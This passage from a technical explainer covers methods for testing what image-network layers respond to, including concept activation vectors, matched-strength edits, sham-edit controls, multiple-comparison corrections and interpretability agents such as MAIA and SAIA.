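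A simpler version subtracts the random set's average activations from the concept set's. In this version, $v$ is a concept activation vector whose examples were chosen by the layer's score instead of by a person. The shift $u_j$ is also a concept activation vector, because the average difference between edited and original pictures equals the difference between their averages. The agreement formula therefore compares the concept activation vector for "scores highly" with the one for "has modification $j$".

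Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, explain why the difference of averages is the better choice here. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the first of two channels, and the brightness of the picture adds the same random amount to both. The difference of averages is (2, 0), which matches the concept's effect. A classifier detects the concept better if it subtracts the second channel from the first, because brightness then cancels out. But its weights are then proportional to (1, −1), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the concept's true direction.

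The same study includes a test similar to the agreement test. Pahde and colleagues made pairs of pictures with and without a known feature, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin or extra brightness in a hand X-ray. They calculated the cosine between a concept activation vector and the shift for each pair, and averaged the cosines. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the difference of averages matched the true shifts significantly better than the classifier's weights did, although the classifier separated the two sets better. Averaging the cosines of individual pairs also shows whether the pictures move consistently, which the cosine of the average shift can hide.

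Later methods mostly keep the difference of averages. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the pictures from the average of the concept pictures, which gives a shorter vector in the same direction. *ConEx* (2026) uses the plain difference and describes it as more robust than a classifier. In *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a linear classifier again separated concepts especially well, but removing its direction from the activations affected performance on pictures without the concept.

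A concept activation vector also depends on its comparison pictures. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the result changes with the random pictures drawn. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of comparison set could substantially change a vector's meaning in a skin cancer task. It also showed that one vector can represent several related concepts, or a concept only when it appears in a particular part of the picture. In this test, $v$ therefore describes everything that differs between the top and bottom groups. Repeating the calculation with random photographs in place of the bottom group shows how much the result depends on that group.

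Two groups can differ even when their averages match. If a channel gives 0 or 10 for the top photographs and always 5 for the bottom ones, both averages can be 5. In *Visual DNA*, Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues instead compare the full distribution of every unit's activations. They measure the average distance that values in one distribution must move to form the other, which is 5 in this example. They also rescale each unit to a common range so that units with large values don't dominate. The same rescaling is sensible before calculating $u_j$ and $v$.

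### From a layer's response to the classifier's answer

A modification can move photographs towards a layer's top group without changing their predicted category. Kim and colleagues used concept activation vectors to test the answer directly. If $h_k(a)$ is the network's score for category $k$ when the layer's activations are $a$, the effect of a small step along the vector $v_C$ for a concept is

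$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C.$$

The measure is the share of pictures in the category for which $S(x)$ is positive. By this measure, "striped" was important for zebras and "red" for fire engines in GoogLeNet.

To check the measure against a known answer, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were reliable for some networks and partly or wholly random for others. A network that relied on the captions should do badly without them. For cabs, the networks were accurate without captions, and the measure gave the picture more weight than the caption. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied between networks, and the measure closely followed it. When 50 people used maps of important pixels to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

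The step along $v_C$ changes the network's activations directly and may produce activations that no real picture would. Recording the category scores of the modified photographs avoids this problem, so the two checks complement each other.

### Comparing modifications at equal distance

Petrini and colleagues compared deformation with noise that changed the pixels by the same Euclidean distance. *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm* (Murphy, 2026) applied the same matching to blur, hue rotation, random noise and fading, using 200 ImageNet photographs and a small vision transformer.

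Murphy first retrained the transformer with random noise added wherever a layer reads its input. Each picture then produces a spread of possible readings instead of a single one, and the measure of response is how much the spreads for the original and modified pictures overlap. With probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ for each possible reading, the overlap is

$$\text{BC}=\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}.$$

The overlap between two spreads of readings is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no readings. For example, if one picture gives readings A and B equally often, and another gives B and C equally often, the overlap is 0.5.

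At equal pixel distance, the network responded most to blur and least to fading, both in the sixth layer and at the final readout. The four modifications ranked in broadly the same order in both places, but all were easier to distinguish at the readout. This is possible because the measurements came from the class token, which starts identical for every picture and gathers information as it passes through the layers.

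The ranking comes from one small network, which the added noise had altered. The overlap also shows only that the network can distinguish a blurred picture from a sharp one, not whether blurring moves the picture towards a group that the layer singles out. Applying the agreement formula to modifications of equal pixel distance would show whether it does.

The strengths of some modifications are easy to match. If a photograph has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1 and is at a distance of 100 from a uniform picture of its average colour, fading it by 10% towards that colour moves it by 10. Random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ moves it by about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388$\sigma$, so a $\sigma$ of about 0.026 gives the same distance. For blur and hue, a program can try different strengths until the distance is right. Some photographs can't reach the chosen distance under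 every modification. For example, changing the hue of a grey photograph has no effect. The comparison should leave such photographs out.

Two modifications with the same pixel distance from the original image may differ in how visible they are and how much useful information they remove. Jiang and colleagues instead matched shape and texture suppression by how much each made the categories harder to separate. A ranking is more convincing if it holds under both kinds of matching.

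### Agents that retrieve and edit images

Language models can now carry out much of this test. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA from GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts pictures. MAIA writes short programs to retrieve the 15 photographs that most activate a unit, generate or edit pictures, and measure the unit's response. It often starts by retrieving photographs and proposing a label, then tests the label with edits such as adding antelope horns to a horse. It revises the label and repeats the process until it settles on an answer.

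The researchers compared MAIA with MILAN, which labels a unit from the photographs that activate it most, without further tests. For 100 units from each of three networks, they generated new pictures that should activate the unit if its label were right, and others that shouldn't. MAIA's labels predicted strong activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and were often about as good as those of human experts using the same tools.

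The MAIA paper also compares labels with a known answer, using 85 artificial units built from a program that detects named objects and features. People saw the true label and chose which of two descriptions matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to an expert's in 53%, though the experts had labelled only a quarter of the units.

MAIA did worse when it could use only retrieved photographs or only generated images, so retrieval and editing were both useful. A better image generator improved its results, which suggests that the quality of its tools limited its performance.

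Another experiment tested whether the labels could help with a practical task. A ResNet-18 had learned to identify four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against a particular kind of background. The researchers took the 50 most informative units in the network's last layer, and MAIA selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. The researchers then trained a new readout on those 22 units, using the same unbalanced pictures, and tested it on pictures with different combinations of breed and background.

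| Units used by the readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, all 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen statistically | 75.7% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

Using fewer units doesn't explain the improvement, because 22 units chosen statistically did much worse. The result suggests that editing images helped MAIA separate the dog from its usual background, which is the same problem as separating geese from lawns.

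The editing program MAIA used also sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. The researchers warn that MAIA can look for evidence that confirms its first idea and draw conclusions from too few pictures, so a person still needs to supervise it.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) addressed this with a successor called SAIA, which studies a classifier's outputs instead of single units. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes descriptions of pictures of the object with and without the proposed property. If the classifier's scores for the two sets of pictures generated from these descriptions don't differ enough, SAIA tries other explanations. It can do this for up to 10 rounds but usually stops after two to four.

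The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers whose weaknesses they knew. One gave birds a lower score unless they were on a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores better than the conclusions of an agent like MAIA did, even when the researchers ran 10 such agents and kept the best answer. SAIA also found that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

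Combinations of properties were harder. When a classifier required two properties together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both in 80% of cases, but it found both in only 20% when either property was enough. The MAIA-like agent never found both. These percentages are rough because there were only five classifiers of each kind. Li and colleagues think SAIA often stopped once it had found one sufficient property. The agreement test can fail in the same way if an experimenter stops at the first property that passes.

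*AnyBottle* (2026) still uses an agent of this kind, which retrieves, generates and edits pictures for up to 25 rounds before it must name a feature. Running such agents on whole layers can be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with a newer language model, and labelling 100 units cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. After the first run, about 10 of the ResNet-50 units and about 20 of the transformer units had no label.

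These agents can propose candidate properties that a person would miss, but they choose their edits as they go, without matching strengths or measuring what else each edit changes. A practical approach is to have an agent suggest properties using half of the photographs, then test those properties on the other half with modifications and strengths fixed in advance.

### Edits that change more than one property

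Blur lowers contrast as well as removing detail, and shuffling patches adds seams. To find out how much these side effects matter, we can measure every candidate property before and after each modification. If a blur lowers contrast by 15%, we can apply a 15% contrast reduction on its own and compare the shifts. For shuffling, we can copy the seams onto the original picture without moving any patches, as Burgert and colleagues did. In the worked example, if the seams alone also shift the shallow layer by (1, 0, 0), moving the patches had no effect of its own.

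Another check is to make the same edit in a different way. For example, Gaussian blur and motion blur both remove detail but leave different traces. If both produce similar shifts, that would suggest the layer responds to the loss of detail rather than to the traces of one type of blur.

In *Substance or Style* (2023), Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues trained small readouts to identify, from the final activations of six networks, which of 30 modifications a picture had undergone. The readouts were 93% to 98% accurate. In a second task, the readouts had to assign modifications to broader groups, including some versions they had not seen in training. For a network trained to classify, the readout assigned new kinds of noise to the right group 61% of the time and new artistic styles 42% of the time. A readout can therefore detect the particular modifications it was trained on without recognising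 the general property they share.

### Unnatural images

A layer may respond to signs that a picture is artificial rather than to the property the experimenter meant to change. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) compared 793 photographs of scenes with generated pictures of similar content. They recorded the activations of 64 units near the output of InceptionV3, a convolutional network, and identified units that responded to objects such as desks or cars.

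When a photograph contained an object that matched a unit's label, the unit responded more strongly to the photograph in 66% of comparisons with pictures generated from a list of the same objects, and in 74% of comparisons with pictures generated from the photograph itself. Missing objects may explain some of the difference for pictures generated from lists, but pictures generated from photographs kept the original layout. Blurring and compression did not fully explain the difference either.

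For units that had responded very strongly to the photograph, the figures rose to 96% and 92%. These are probably inflated, because a unit chosen for its unusually strong response to one picture will tend to respond less to almost any other. This is also the reason not to modify the top photographs.

The control is a sham edit, $T_0$, which runs the picture through the same program without changing the property. The corrected shift is

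$$u_j=\langle f(T_jx)-f(T_0x)\rangle.$$

If an editing program replaces a lawn with sand, the sham edit could replace it with a different lawn. Both pictures then contain traces of the program, so most of the traces' effect cancels when the two pictures are compared.

### Many comparisons and missing candidates

Testing 10 properties in 12 layers gives 120 results, and about six would pass a 5% significance test by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004.

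The test also requires an estimate of how large an agreement can arise by chance. In a layer with 512 channels that vary equally and independently, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04. Real channels vary together, so chance agreements can be much larger. A safer method is to draw random pairs of groups from the same collection, calculate $v$ for each pair and count how often its agreement with $u_j$ is as strong as the real one. Reaching a significance threshold of 0.0004 takes at least 2,400 random pairs. Random groups don't resemble groups retrieved by a score, so it is worth repeating the comparison with groups retrieved by random directions in the layer.

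Kim and colleagues used a related check. They typically made each concept activation vector 500 times, using different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" seemed important for zebras until this check ruled it out. But the concept pictures stayed the same in every run, so the check can't show whether another set of dotted pictures would give the same result.

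No correction can help if the right property isn't on the list. One sign of a missing property is that no weighted sum of the tested shifts $u_j$ comes close to $v$. The measure of closeness is the share of the squared length of $v$ that the nearest weighted sum accounts for. Three random directions in a layer with 512 equally variable channels would account for about 0.6% on average, so a share of 70% would be informative, while a share of 5% would leave most of the difference unexplained. The measure is useless for the worked example because three shifts in three channels can reproduce any $v$ exactly.

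One way to look for relevant properties that weren't measured is to predict each photograph's score from the measured properties, then examine the photographs with the largest errors. In the worked example, these might include a goose on sand with a high score and an empty lawn with a low one. Any new candidate property found this way needs its own test on photographs that weren't used to find it.

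### An untrained network, held-out images and a second design

Running the procedure on the same network with random weights shows which results require training. If blur has the same agreement and crosses the same share of the gap before and after training, the result is little evidence of what the network has learned. The untrained network should retrieve its own top and bottom photographs, because the groups chosen by the trained network may not produce different responses in it. Several sets of random weights are better than one, since each gives different filters.

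Candidate properties should be tested on held-out images, because the top photographs have unusually high scores partly by chance, and a property chosen to fit them will fit new photographs less well. After choosing the candidates, the experimenter retrieves new top and bottom groups from the unused half and calculates $v$ again. The photographs for the modifications should come from the same half but belong to neither group. A second collection, taken with other cameras and in other places, would also show whether the result depends on habits of the original photographers, such as photographing geese on grass.

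Repeating the test on a second network design shows whether the result is specific to the first. The two networks can be compared by their agreements and shares of the gap, but not by their vectors, because channel 12 in one network has no particular relation to channel 12 in another. The comparison should preferably cover several depths, since layers at the same relative depth may have very different receptive fields. Training both designs on the same pictures and categories makes it easier to attribute a difference to the design. Even then, a result from one design may not hold for the other, as happened with the early layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-50.
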